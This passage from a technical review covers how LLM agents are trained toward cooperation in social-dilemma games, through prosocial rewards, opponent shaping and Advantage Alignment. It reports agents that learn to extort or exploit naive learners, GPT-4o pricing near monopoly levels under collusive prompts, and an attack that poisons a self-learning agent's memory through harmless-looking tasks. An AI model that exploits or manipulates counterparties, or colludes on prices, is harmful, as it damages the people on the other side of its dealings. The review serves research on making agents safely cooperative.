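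The envy term α protects the agent from extortion. If an extortioner keeps three times as much of the gains over mutual defection as its victim does, its lead grows by 2 points for each point the victim gains by cooperating more. Cooperating therefore stops being worthwhile for the victim once α exceeds 1/2. In general, an agent with envy α refuses any extortion factor above 1 + 1/α, while an agent with guilt but no envy would accept any factor.

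Mutual defection is perfectly equal, however, so it carries no penalty at all. Two inequity-averse agents that expect the worst of each other will both defect, and neither will want to change. If the agent has to move first or at the same time, and it thinks the partner will cooperate with probability p whatever it does, cooperating is better only if

$$p > \frac{1+4\alpha}{4(\alpha+\beta)}$$

With β = 1/2, p must exceed 1/2 for an agent without envy and 3/4 for one with α = 1/2. The envy term, which protects against extortion, therefore makes cooperation harder to start. Chat models have an advantage here over networks trained from scratch, because many of them cooperate readily before any game training.

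In longer games, researchers usually compare running tallies instead of single rounds. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, use the standard version, in which each agent's tally is its latest reward plus a faded copy of the old tally:

$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$$

A tally gives the agent something like a sense of debt. Suppose the tally fades very slowly, and one of two cooperating agents defects by accident and goes 4 points ahead. In the next round, the other agent defects to catch up. If β exceeds 1/4, the first agent does best to cooperate in that round, because getting 0 points and ending level is better than getting 1 point and staying 4 ahead. The two agents are then level and can go back to cooperating, whereas two tit-for-tat players would have kept retaliating in turn.

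*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines altruism and fairness in one reward. If we simply add w times the partner's payoff to the inequity-aversion formula, the agent cooperates with cooperators when 3w + 4β > 1 and still defects on defectors when 3w < 1 + 4α. A little altruism therefore reduces the guilt (β) needed for cooperation, and enough envy (α) keeps the agent from becoming exploitable.

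Equality is a poor target when the parties' situations differ, a problem that *Fairness over Equality* (2026) examines. In Trust-and-Split, ideal play gives one player 100 points in a round and the other nothing. The player with the losing hand is behind, so envy gives it another reason to claim coins. Equalizing points within the round would mean giving the winning hand one-eleventh of the coins, for about 9 points each, whereas alternating who gets the 100 points would average 50 each. The plain weighted sum does better because the player with the losing hand gives up 5 points so that the other can gain 50, which is worthwhile at any weight above 0.1. Keeping a running tally partly fixes inequity aversion because the hands change between rounds, but it wouldn't help at a clinic where one patient's case is more urgent.

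### Payoffs that the agent cannot see

All these formulas require knowing the other side's payoff. In a simulated game, the designer knows it. The finished agent doesn't need it, because the reward is only used in training. Training on real negotiations is harder, since a counterparty rarely reveals what a deal was worth to it. If the agent relied on the counterparty's word, the counterparty would benefit from exaggerating.

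In Mohamed and colleagues' solution, each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what it sees happening to the others. They tested this with small neural networks in three games. In one, some agents must give up reward to pull a lever so that others can leave a room. In another, agents must clean a river so that apples keep growing, and in the third they must leave enough apples for the trees to recover. The best of these agents beat agents trained only on their own reward in all three games, in total return and in Nash welfare, a measure that is low if any agent gets very little.

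In the lever and river games, they also matched agents that saw the others' true rewards. In the river game with inequity aversion, they produced more than those agents, and their worst-off agent got more than twice as much. In the third game, agents that saw the true rewards got a higher total, but nearly all of the extra went to a single agent.

That last result recurred in milder forms. In a task where one agent has to take on the costly role of pulling a lever, Mohamed and colleagues found that the most productive configurations often left one agent with almost nothing. When they gave the agents a tally that carried over between episodes, they began to share the role. So a high group total can hide something close to exploitation, even among agents with prosocial rewards.

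The method works best when everyone values the same things equally. Otherwise, the agent estimates what it would have gained in the other's place rather than what the other gained. In Trust-and-Split, an agent with the winning hand would overestimate the value of its partner's coins tenfold.

### A penalty for betrayal

A reward based on a moral rule need not include the partner's payoff. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, fine-tuned a small, 2-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 2 on the iterated prisoner's dilemma and compared several rewards. The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. The deontological reward did not depend on the action's consequences. The agent lost a fixed amount, ξ, for defecting on a partner who had cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise received nothing. Another reward combined this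 penalty with the agent's own payoff.

Combining the game's payoff with a penalty ξ above 1 rewards tit-for-tat, though without a rule for the first move. After the partner has cooperated, defecting gains 1 point but incurs the penalty, so cooperating is better. After the partner has defected, the penalty doesn't apply, so defecting is better by 1 point. With the penalty alone, both moves earn zero after a defection, so training favors neither. The agent's behavior then depends on its earlier habits or on what carries over from learning to cooperate after the partner cooperates.

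Judged by the current round's reward, the rewards so far compare as follows:

| Reward | Facing cooperation | Facing defection |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Defect | Defect |
| Own payoff plus w times the other's, w > 1/3 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Inequity aversion, β > 1/4 | Cooperate | Defect |
| Penalty for betrayal only | Cooperate | Either |
| Own payoff with penalty, ξ > 1 | Cooperate | Defect |

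Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi trained the model against either a fixed tit-for-tat player or a second model that was also learning. Tit-for-tat is an easy partner because it cooperates once the model does, so the model gets hardly any practice at facing unprovoked defection.

In another experiment, the model first trained on its own payoff until it played selfishly, then trained on a moral reward and unlearned the selfish strategy. Someone who has trained a negotiating agent on profit alone may therefore be able to repair it instead of starting again.

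Some of the moral strategies also carried over from the prisoner's dilemma to other two-player games with small payoff tables. An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, doubt that this shows much generalization, because the training was long and the test games resembled the training game. They instead trained Qwen-3-4B on written dilemmas, rewarding both the decision and the reasoning behind it. On dilemmas held out from training, the model's agreement with utilitarian decisions rose by 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a separately trained version's agreement with deontological decisions rose by 0.45. Claude Sonnet 4 had labeled the answers as utilitarian or deontological, so the models partly learned its interpretation of these theories. The written dilemmas also have no partner who might defect, so the results don't show whether the models can be exploited.

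### What if everyone acted like this?

A further formula comes from the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull. Their *homo moralis* weighs its own expected payoff against the payoff it would get if the other player used the same strategy:

$$u(x,\hat y) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,\hat y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

Here x is the agent's strategy, ŷ is what it expects the other to do, and κ is the weight on the moral question. When κ = 0, the agent is *homo economicus*, the purely selfish actor of economic theory.

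If both players move at once, cooperating loses 1 point whatever the partner is expected to do, and gains 2 points in the imagined world where everyone does the same. Cooperating is therefore better when 2κ > 1 − κ, which again gives κ > 1/3. This condition doesn't depend on the partner's expected behavior, so an agent with κ above 1/3 cooperates unconditionally.

The same formula produces a reciprocal agent instead of an exploitable one when one player moves first and the other sees the move. In this version of the game, a strategy has three parts: what to do when going first, what to do after cooperation, and what to do after defection. If everyone cooperates first and returns cooperation, nobody has to respond to a defection. The moral term is then the same whatever the agent would do after a defection, so that choice depends only on the agent's own payoff, which favors defecting.

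Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained GPT-4o on this sequential version using supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. For each type of agent, they wrote 400 examples with different payoffs, worked out the best plan under that agent's formula, and trained the model to reproduce the reasoning and the answer. The moral agent had κ = 0.5. The next table gives cooperation rates over six sets of payoffs, alongside figures from an earlier experiment with 112 people.

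| | Moving first | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Fine-tuned as *homo economicus* | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned as *homo moralis* | 98% | 89% | 6% |

On these averages GPT-4o was already a conditional cooperator, so the moral fine-tuning had little to add. GPT-4o's reciprocity was somewhat fragile, since it also cooperated after defections when given the exact instructions that the human participants had read. The two models differed in how they responded to payoffs. In one of the six games, mutual cooperation paid each player 45, while a cooperator and a defector got 10 and 90, an average of 50. Answering cooperation with defection would therefore pay more if everyone acted alike and took turns in the two roles. GPT-4o still returned cooperation 90% of the time in this game. The moral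 agent did so 32% of the time, although it also cooperated with defectors 38% of the time.

The selfish agent was wrong to always cooperate first in these games. Given its stated expectations, defecting first would have earned it a higher payoff. Lu and colleagues suspect the mistake came from their training data, which contained many cases where cooperating first was correct.

They also fitted a formula with α, β and κ to the agents' choices, to see which preferences the training had instilled. The moral agent had an estimated κ of 0.41, close to the intended 0.5, but it also had a β of 0.44, although the training examples assumed a β of zero. The model seems to have learned something broader and vaguer than the formula. Its behavior as a seller also suggests this. Two competing firms make more profit if both charge the monopoly price, so asking "what if everyone did this?" should lead a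 profit-maximizing *homo moralis* toward higher prices. But when the prompt stressed competition, the moral agent priced well below the ordinary competitive equilibrium.

Describing the preference in the prompt is an alternative that requires no further training. Lu and colleagues told the original GPT-4o either that it was self-interested or that it was morally motivated, without giving it a formula, and it cooperated at high rates in both cases.

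### From games to other settings

Few deployed agents will face a bare table of payoffs, so it matters whether this training carries over to other settings. *Pedagogical Games* (ICML 2026) tested a model trained with explicit moral rewards on numerical games alone, with no moral language in the training. The model took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in interactive environments with unrelated content.

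The improvement occurred only when training used iterated public goods games and the complexity of those games matched the model's ability. Training on two-player reciprocity games didn't transfer.

The result in the first condition is a problem for anyone who wants an agent that is both cooperative and hard to exploit. Two-player games are the natural place to learn whom to cooperate with, but in this experiment nothing learned from them carried over. The behavior that did carry over may be closer to general harmlessness than to reciprocity. A lower rate of harmful actions is good in itself, but an unconditional cooperator would also achieve it.

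Public goods games don't guarantee success either. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) took agents through a curriculum of increasingly complex games, and the agents' payoffs in a public goods game with punishment fell by 27.4%. Letting agents send each other a single word raised cooperation from 0% to 48.3% in a four-player stag hunt, a game where cooperating pays only if enough others join in. The curriculum had no moral reward, so this isn't a failed replication of *Pedagogical Games*, but it does show that practice in social dilemmas can teach agents to play worse.

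### Who sets the weights

Someone has to choose w, β or κ, and leaving the terms out of the reward doesn't produce a neutral agent. When Lu and colleagues fitted their formula to GPT-4o before any game training, they got an envy weight of 0.04 and a guilt weight of 0.61, compared with 0.16 and 0.24 for people. They present these numbers as a summary of behavior in a few games, not as the model's true preferences. Still, general post-training seems to have already set the weights to values that few users would pick for an agent that bargains on their behalf.

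Giving weight to the counterparty's gain can work against the user in a plain haggle over price, where every dollar one side gives up goes to the other. An inequity-averse agent that is ahead loses 1 by handing over a dollar and narrows the gap by 2, so it gives money away if β exceeds 1/2. GPT-4o's estimated β is above 1/2. In ultimatum games, where one player proposes a split and the other can refuse it, GPT-4o offered equal shares 96% of the time and people 51%, though caution about a refusal could explain some of this. A β between 1/4 and 1/2 suits a user better because, with the running payoffs, it is enough for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and the agent still keeps what it wins in a haggle. An agent that uses a weighted sum with w between 1/3 and 1 also keeps its winnings, but it remains open to exploitation in the dilemma.

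Lu and colleagues cite a study by Bonnefon and colleagues in which people approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, and wanted others to buy them, but for themselves preferred cars that protected their passengers. The same problem could easily arise with prosocial agents. Each user benefits when other people's agents put weight on everyone's payoffs, but has a reason to choose a selfish agent.

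One option is to take the weights from the users. Psychologists measure how much a person values others' outcomes relative to their own with a short series of allocation choices, called social value orientation, and *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses this measure to make language models act more like particular people. The result converts directly into a reward, with an angle φ in place of w:

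$$u_i = \cos\varphi\;\pi_i + \sin\varphi\;\pi_j$$

Equal concern corresponds to an angle of 45°, and the w = 1/3 threshold to about 18°. Matching an agent's concern for others to its user's respects the user's values, but it has the same flaw as the weighted sum, so generous users would get exploitable agents.

Who counts as "the other" also matters. In Lu and colleagues' pricing game, cooperation between the two sellers is collusion at the customers' expense. Under prompts that hinted at collusion, the original GPT-4o charged nearly the monopoly price, and the moral agent charged the least of the three agents. Customers would prefer the moral agent, but the shareholders of the firm that deployed it might not. A reward that counts only the players' payoffs can make an agent worse for everyone else, so the choice of reward can't be left entirely to the two users.

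Reciprocity is often in a selfish user's interest too. Suppose a selfish agent moves first in the running prisoner's dilemma example, knowing how the user's agent will respond. If the user's agent is selfish, it will defect even if the first mover cooperates, so the first mover defects and the user gets 1 point. If the user's agent maximizes the sum, the first mover defects and gets 4, leaving the user with nothing. If the user's agent is inequity-averse with β above 1/4, or follows the penalty rule, the first mover does best by cooperating. The user then gets 3, so a purely selfish user should prefer this agent to the other two.

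The argument depends on the first mover knowing what kind of agent it faces. If it can't tell, the user gains nothing from the agent's concern for others. Even if it can tell, once it has cooperated, the user would earn 4 instead of 3 by overriding the agent and defecting. A first mover who foresees this will not cooperate.

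## Influencing how the other agent learns

Opponent shaping trains an agent to account for, and influence, how the other agent learns. ("Opponent" here means any other player, friendly or not.) Unlike prosocial reward terms, which change what an agent is trying to achieve, it usually leaves the agent selfish. For example, if Viktor's agent keeps training on its own record, Nadia's agent affects both tonight's budget and how Viktor's agent behaves next month, because Viktor's agent will do more of whatever works well for it tonight.

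### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, turned this idea into an update rule, LOLA. Write V¹ for the agent's expected return and V² for the other player's. Both depend on both players' parameters, θ¹ and θ². A naive learner adjusts θ¹ to raise V¹ at the current θ². A LOLA agent assumes that the other player is about to take one naive learning step, and raises V¹ at the point where that step will end:

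$$V^1(\theta^1,\;\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2), \qquad \Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

Here η is the size of the other player's step. The step depends on θ¹, so the agent can influence it. For small steps, this gives the update

$$\Delta\theta^1=\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

where δ is the agent's own step size. The first term is the naive learner's update. The second multiplies how much the agent gains from a change in the other's parameters by how much the agent's parameters alter the direction in which the other learns.

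A simplified game shows why this favors reciprocity over plain kindness. Suppose the other player cooperates in a share q of rounds, regardless of the history. The agent cooperates with probability b after a defection and b + r after cooperation, so r is its reciprocity. With the running payoffs, a player's average score is 1, plus 3 times the other's cooperation rate, minus its own rate. The agent's rate is b + rq, so

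$$V^1=1+3q-(b+rq), \qquad V^2=1+3(b+rq)-q$$

As long as q stays fixed, raising b or r costs the agent points, and a naive learner lowers both. But the other player's next learning step is η(3r − 1), which depends on r and not on b. Through that step, each unit of extra r gains the agent 3η(3 − r), while extra b gains it nothing. At q = 0.5, r = 0 and η = 0.1, LOLA's gradient for r is −0.5 + 0.9 = +0.4, and its gradient for b stays at −1. The agent learns to cooperate after cooperation and to defect after defection, which is tit-for-tat. (If η were below about 0.06, the naive term would win and r would fall too.)

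Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on an iterated prisoner's dilemma in which an agent scores 0 for defecting on a cooperator, −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection and −3 for cooperating with a defector. Over 50 training runs, each agent averaged −1.98 a round when two naive learners played each other and −1.06 when two LOLA agents did. The LOLA agents' play matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for the naive learners. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the learner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other, but the LOLA agent gained more.

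Foerster and colleagues tested whether a smarter agent could exploit LOLA in the same way. When they used an agent that anticipates LOLA's own update, both agents did slightly worse. They warned that a method that searches more widely than gradient-based methods might still succeed.

### Why LOLA doesn't suit language models

LOLA needs the other player's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, which a rival firm is unlikely to share. An agent can instead fit a model of the other player to its observed moves, but this worked less well in the Coin Game, where two players collect colored coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points. LOLA agents took their own color about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60% of the time when they had to estimate them.

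The second derivative is another obstacle because it has an entry for every pair of parameters, one from each player. For two adapters with a million parameters each, that is a trillion entries. Programs can avoid writing them all out, but estimates from sampled games are noisy. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, where a policy has only five parameters, the match with tit-for-tat fell from 81% to 66% when Foerster and colleagues replaced exact gradients with sampled ones. Advantage Alignment, covered in the next section, removes the second derivatives.

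LOLA also assumes that the other player is naive, which is false whenever two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behavior as "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in turn. This does little harm in the prisoner's dilemma but is disastrous in Chicken, where two drivers head for each other. A driver who swerves loses a few points, but each loses 100 if they crash. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) reports that two LOLA agents averaged −86 because each kept driving straight to teach the other to swerve.

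### Many episodes as one long game

M-FOS, a method from Lu, Willi and colleagues, needs no formula for how the other player learns. It treats a whole episode of the game as a single move in a longer game. After each episode, the other player updates its policy by whatever method it uses, and M-FOS chooses the policy that its own player will use next. M-FOS is rewarded for its player's total over all the episodes, so it can learn by ordinary trial and error which behavior now will lead the other player to act in ways that earn its own player more later.

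In the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before, M-FOS did much better than LOLA against a naive learner:

| Pairing | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA, naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS, naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS, LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Two M-FOS agents | −1.01 | −1.01 |

M-FOS first plays tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperates, then alternates between something like extortion and outright defection. The learner adjusts too slowly to keep up and scores below −2, the payoff it could have secured by always defecting. Extortion alone could not have pushed it that low. Against an opponent that works out its best response before each episode, this approach fails, and M-FOS instead settles on a close approximation of Press and Dyson's extortion strategy. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna,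 Lu and colleagues, 2026), a retrospective on unexpected results, reports that both LOLA's tit-for-tat and M-FOS's extortion surprised the researchers.

Lu, Willi and colleagues trained M-FOS both with policy gradients and with a genetic algorithm, which tries random changes and keeps the best, and they reported the better result. With policy gradients, M-FOS and LOLA each scored about −1.0. M-FOS exploited LOLA only when trained with the genetic algorithm, much as Foerster and colleagues had feared.

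The last row of the table comes from a different training schedule, which starts with naive learners as partners and gradually replaces them with other M-FOS agents. Agents trained this way learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat. So the same algorithm learns to exploit or reciprocate depending on its training partners, as *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) also notes.

M-FOS uses one network to choose policies and another to play. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, merged the two into a single recurrent network, SHAPER. It needs memory of the current episode to reward or punish the other player's moves, and memory of earlier episodes to track how that player is changing. SHAPER therefore keeps its memory when a new episode starts and clears it only after the whole series. In the prisoner's dilemma against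 a naive learner, SHAPER averaged −0.1 and the learner averaged −2.8, which is even closer to total exploitation than M-FOS came.

On a grid version of the dilemma, the same method raised both players' scores. Players there collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins before they face each other, and the mix they hold determines their chance of cooperating. Two naive learners playing each other earned 5.6 points each per episode, while SHAPER and a naive learner earned 22.4 and 21.5. In the early episodes, SHAPER picked up nearly all the coins, especially the defect coins. The naive learner was left with cooperate coins, earned some points by using them, and learned to prefer them. This is closer to removing the temptation to defect than to reciprocity, and it works only where one player can reach the coins first.

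### ShapeLLM, step by step

A recurrent network carries its memory in an internal state that language models lack. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, put that memory into the prompt instead. Their method, ShapeLLM, trains two copies of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 (Gemma-2-2b-it), with a LoRA adapter for each. One copy is the shaper and the other a naive learner. Training consists of repeated trials:

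1. The two models play five games in parallel. Each game has five episodes of 20 rounds.
2. Both models see the payoffs and the previous round's moves. The shaper also sees how often each outcome has occurred in the trial so far, for instance "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3".
3. After every episode, the learner updates its adapter to raise its reward per episode. It uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each change.
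4. The shaper's counts carry over into the next episode, so a change in the learner's behavior shows up in them.
5. After all five episodes, the shaper updates its own adapter, also with PPO, to raise its total reward over the trial.

The shaper never sees the learner's parameters. It learns only from the rewards that arrive after the learner has changed.

The prisoner's dilemma uses the running payoffs. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, one player wins a point if the two choices match and the other wins it if they differ. Averages per round after training were:

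| Game | Each of two naive learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, altered shaper reward | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The scores in the first row imply that the learner cooperated in more than 99% of rounds and the shaper in about 3%. During training, the shaper cut its cooperation sharply, held it for a while at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and then slowly reduced it to almost none.

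This outcome is surprising for a reward-maximizing learner, because always defecting would have earned it at least 1 point a round. The same kind of learner learns to defect when it trains with another naive learner, so the shaper must have led it away from defecting. The learner probably cooperated so consistently that it hardly ever tried defecting, and so never learned that defecting had become better. If so, a learner that explores more would be harder to exploit this way.

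The exploitation didn't depend on the learner being cooperative at the start. When Garcia Segura and colleagues chose action labels that made the learner initially cooperate about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, shapers still averaged 3.95 or more. Showing the payoffs as a table weakened the effect, to 3.50 for the shaper and 0.53 for the learner. To test whether the extra information in the prompt was enough by itself, they showed a naive learner outcome counts for the current episode, and it still ended in mutual defection. The counts alone therefore don't explain the exploitation, but remembering earlier episodes may still matter more than training on the total reward for the trial.

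The evidence is still narrow. It comes from one small model that answers with a single token in games with two moves, so the shaper could not promise or threaten anything in words. Garcia Segura and colleagues also trained a new shaper for each opponent and tested it with that same opponent. SHAPER was tested on fresh learners, which is harder, and it is not yet known whether a language model can shape fresh learners too.

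### When shaping helps both sides

In the stag hunt, both players get 4 points if they hunt the stag together, but a lone stag hunter gets nothing and a hare hunter always gets something. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on hare, while every run with a shaper settled on stag. This didn't require the shaper to value the learner's points, because hunting the stag together is also the shaper's best outcome.

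In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish shaper does best by exploiting the learner. Garcia Segura and colleagues therefore raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and changed nothing else, so the learner kept the ordinary payoffs. Both agents ended up cooperating almost all the time.

They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, which sounds more cooperative. In a footnote, they report that this moves the game's equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the learner defects. The shaper's reward for each outcome shows why:

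| Shaper's reward | Both cooperate | Only the learner defects | Only the shaper defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Altered payoff | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Sum of payoffs | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

If the shaper maximizes the sum of both payoffs, or puts any weight above 1/3 on the learner's payoff, cooperating is its better move in each round whatever the learner does. Under the altered payoff, the shaper does better by cooperating when the learner cooperates and defecting when the learner defects, like the inequity-averse agent in the previous section.

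Shaping therefore makes an agent better at steering a learner toward whatever outcome the agent's reward favors, whether cooperative or exploitative. A firm that adds shaping to a purely selfish negotiating agent should expect the agent to cooperate with partners that can shape it in return and to exploit those that can't.

### Models that keep learning

A shaper has little learning to influence in a model whose weights stay fixed between conversations. But an agent that its developer regularly retrains on its past interactions resembles the naive learner in these experiments, though it learns more slowly. Garcia Segura and colleagues point out that opponents could exploit such an agent without knowing anything about how it works. They would only need to reward the behavior they want for a while.

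In ShapeLLM, the learner trained only on games with the shaper. A deployed agent trains on dealings with thousands of counterparties, so any one of them has little influence unless it accounts for a large share of those dealings. Khan and colleagues also note that when a learner's update draws on many different games, a shaper that sees only one of them can't predict the update well. Large trading partners, or many copies of one popular agent, are the more plausible shapers.

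Some agents learn without changing their weights, by writing down lessons from earlier tasks and consulting them later. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes an attack on such agents in which the attacker can't edit the agent's memory and can only choose which tasks to submit. Every task and every stored lesson is harmless by itself, but together they make the agent less safe, so checking each interaction separately won't catch the attack.

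Switching learning off isn't a complete defense either, because it protects a model only if the frozen policy already withdraws cooperation from defectors. Khan and colleagues stopped a naive learner from updating after two episodes, which SHAPER had never encountered in training. SHAPER adapted and played close to the best response to the frozen policy. It defected freely if the learner was cooperative when its updates stopped, and settled into mutual defection if not.

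### Discovering a shaping rule automatically

Researchers designed LOLA's formula by hand, while what M-FOS and SHAPER learn is hidden inside a network. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a computer to search for the learning rule itself. Under their method, DUOS, an agent starts each "lifetime" with a random policy. After every 20-round match, a second network reads the agent's own record of play and decides how much to raise or lower its odds of cooperating in each situation. Lee and colleagues trained this second network to maximize the agent's return over its whole lifetime. In the first stage of training, the opponents were copies of the agent in 40% of lifetimes, naive learners in another 40%, and agents that almost always cooperated or almost always defected in the rest.

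The finished rule has no access to the opponent's parameters, rewards or learning method. In a prisoner's dilemma that pays 5 for defecting on a cooperator, naive learners were cooperating with DUOS in 92.9% of rounds by the end of 50 matches, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match, the naive learners cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. So their high cooperation depended on how DUOS changed its policy over time.

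Two copies of DUOS reached 99.8% mutual cooperation, partly because in training games between copies, each was rewarded with the average of both players' returns. As a result, DUOS has learned to cooperate with copies of itself and exploit simpler learners, which is good for whoever deploys it but not for the users on the other side.

Lee and colleagues also tried to make the rule harder to exploit. They repeatedly froze it, trained new opponents to take advantage of it, and added those opponents to its training partners. In matching pennies, this cut its exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144.

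DUOS did less well outside the games it trained on. When Lee and colleagues applied the rule from the prisoner's dilemma to Chicken, it drove straight against SHAPER and M-FOS, which also drive straight, and most of those games ended in crashes. In the Coin Game, where the search was limited to a more restricted kind of rule, it found one that was almost identical to REINFORCE and did no shaping.

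## Advantage Alignment for language models

LOLA's correction requires too much computation for a language model, and the shaping methods that avoid this computation often produce agents that exploit simpler learners. Advantage Alignment requires little computation, and in most tests its agents reciprocate. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method for small neural networks, and Piche and colleagues adapted it to language models.

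### The update rule

An ordinary policy-gradient method makes an action more or less likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A¹. Advantage Alignment keeps the method and changes the number:

$$A^{*}_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t$$

A¹ₜ is how much better than average the agent did from round t onward, and A²ₜ is the same for the partner. The bracket sums the agent's advantages from earlier rounds, weighting recent rounds most, so it is positive if the agent has lately done better than average and negative if it has done worse. β sets the strength of the added term and is unrelated to the guilt weight in inequity aversion. At β = 0, the rule is ordinary training.

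Everything that multiplies A² acts as a weight on the partner's interests, much like the fixed weight w in a prosocial reward, but this weight changes during the game depending on how well the agent has been doing.

Suppose two untrained agents in the running prisoner's dilemma example each cooperate at random half the time, so a move affects only the current round. Each averages 2 points per round. Mutual cooperation therefore has an advantage of +1 for both agents, and cooperating with a defector has an advantage of −2. In the current round, cooperating has an average advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1.5 for the partner, and defecting has an average advantage of +0.5 for the agent and −1.5 for the partner. Let β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9.

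If both agents cooperated in the last two rounds, the bracket is 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.71, and multiplying by βγ gives a weight of 0.77 on the partner. Cooperating now scores −0.5 + 0.77 × 1.5 = +0.65. If the agent cooperated twice and the partner defected both times, the bracket is −3.42 and the weight is −1.54, so cooperating scores −0.5 − 1.54 × 1.5 = −2.81.

| Last two rounds | Weight on partner | Cooperating now | Defecting now |
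|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | +0.77 | +0.65 | −0.65 |
| Agent cooperated, partner defected | −1.54 | −2.81 | +2.81 |
| Either history, ordinary training | 0 | −0.50 | +0.50 |

Cooperation wins when the weight exceeds 1/3, the same threshold as for a fixed w.

Unlike ordinary self-play, Advantage Alignment pushes the agent toward cooperation after good treatment and away from it after bad, which raises the agent's reciprocity r. When two copies train together, each then faces a more reciprocal partner. Once r passes about 0.37, cooperating raises the agent's own reward, so the ordinary part of the update starts to favor cooperation too.

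The bracket measures how well the agent did, regardless of who caused it. An agent that has just defected on a cooperator twice has advantages of +2 and +2, which puts a weight of 1.54 on the partner and pushes the agent toward cooperating. This discourages long runs of exploitation, but only while the partner's cooperation is still better than average. If the agent learns to expect that cooperation, the advantages and the weight shrink toward zero.

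### Where the rule comes from

Suppose Viktor's agent helped Nadia's agent last night by holding back its unimportant jobs. Nadia's agent would gain if this happened more often, and it will if holding back turns out well for Viktor's agent. That depends partly on what Nadia's agent does tonight, so Nadia's agent should treat Viktor's well after a night that was good for Nadia's agent and badly after a bad one.

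Duque and colleagues derive the formula from two assumptions. Each agent learns to maximize its own expected return, and the partner chooses each move with a probability proportional to the exponential of that move's expected return, scaled by β. The partner's expected returns depend on what the agent does later, so the agent's parameters influence the partner's choices. Working out that influence gives a sum of products, each pairing the agent's advantage in one round with the partner's advantage in a later round. Grouping the products by the later round gives the rule above. (The derivation leaves out a normalizing term, so the rule is an approximation.)

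Advantage Alignment doesn't require second derivatives or access to the partner's parameters. It adds a few multiplications per round, and Piche and colleagues report that training on a single H100 GPU takes about 6 hours for the prisoner's dilemma and 48 hours for Trust-and-Split, with or without it. Duque and colleagues also prove, under a strong assumption about how the policies' parameters work, that LOLA's correction multiplies the two players' advantages in a similar way.

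Another theorem shows that the rule preserves Nash equilibria. If both players are already at an equilibrium, every action they use has an advantage of zero, so the added term vanishes. This helps two agents that have settled on reciprocity, but mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and the rule won't move agents that have fully settled there. Agents therefore have to learn to reciprocate before they settle on defection.

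### Changes for language models

The original method trains a second network to predict each player's average return. Piche and colleagues replaced it with the shared-seed baseline described earlier. For game k out of K, each player's advantage is its discounted return G minus the mean return in the other games:

$$A_t^{(k)} = G_t^{(k)} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m\neq k} G_t^{(m)}$$

The shared seed matters most in Trust-and-Split, where it gives all the games in a group the same secret hands, so the agent gets no credit for a lucky deal. Every token the model writes in a turn gets the same weight A*.

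One LoRA adapter plays both sides in half of the games and plays against a stored earlier version of itself in the other half. In the two splitting games, Piche and colleagues also added a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

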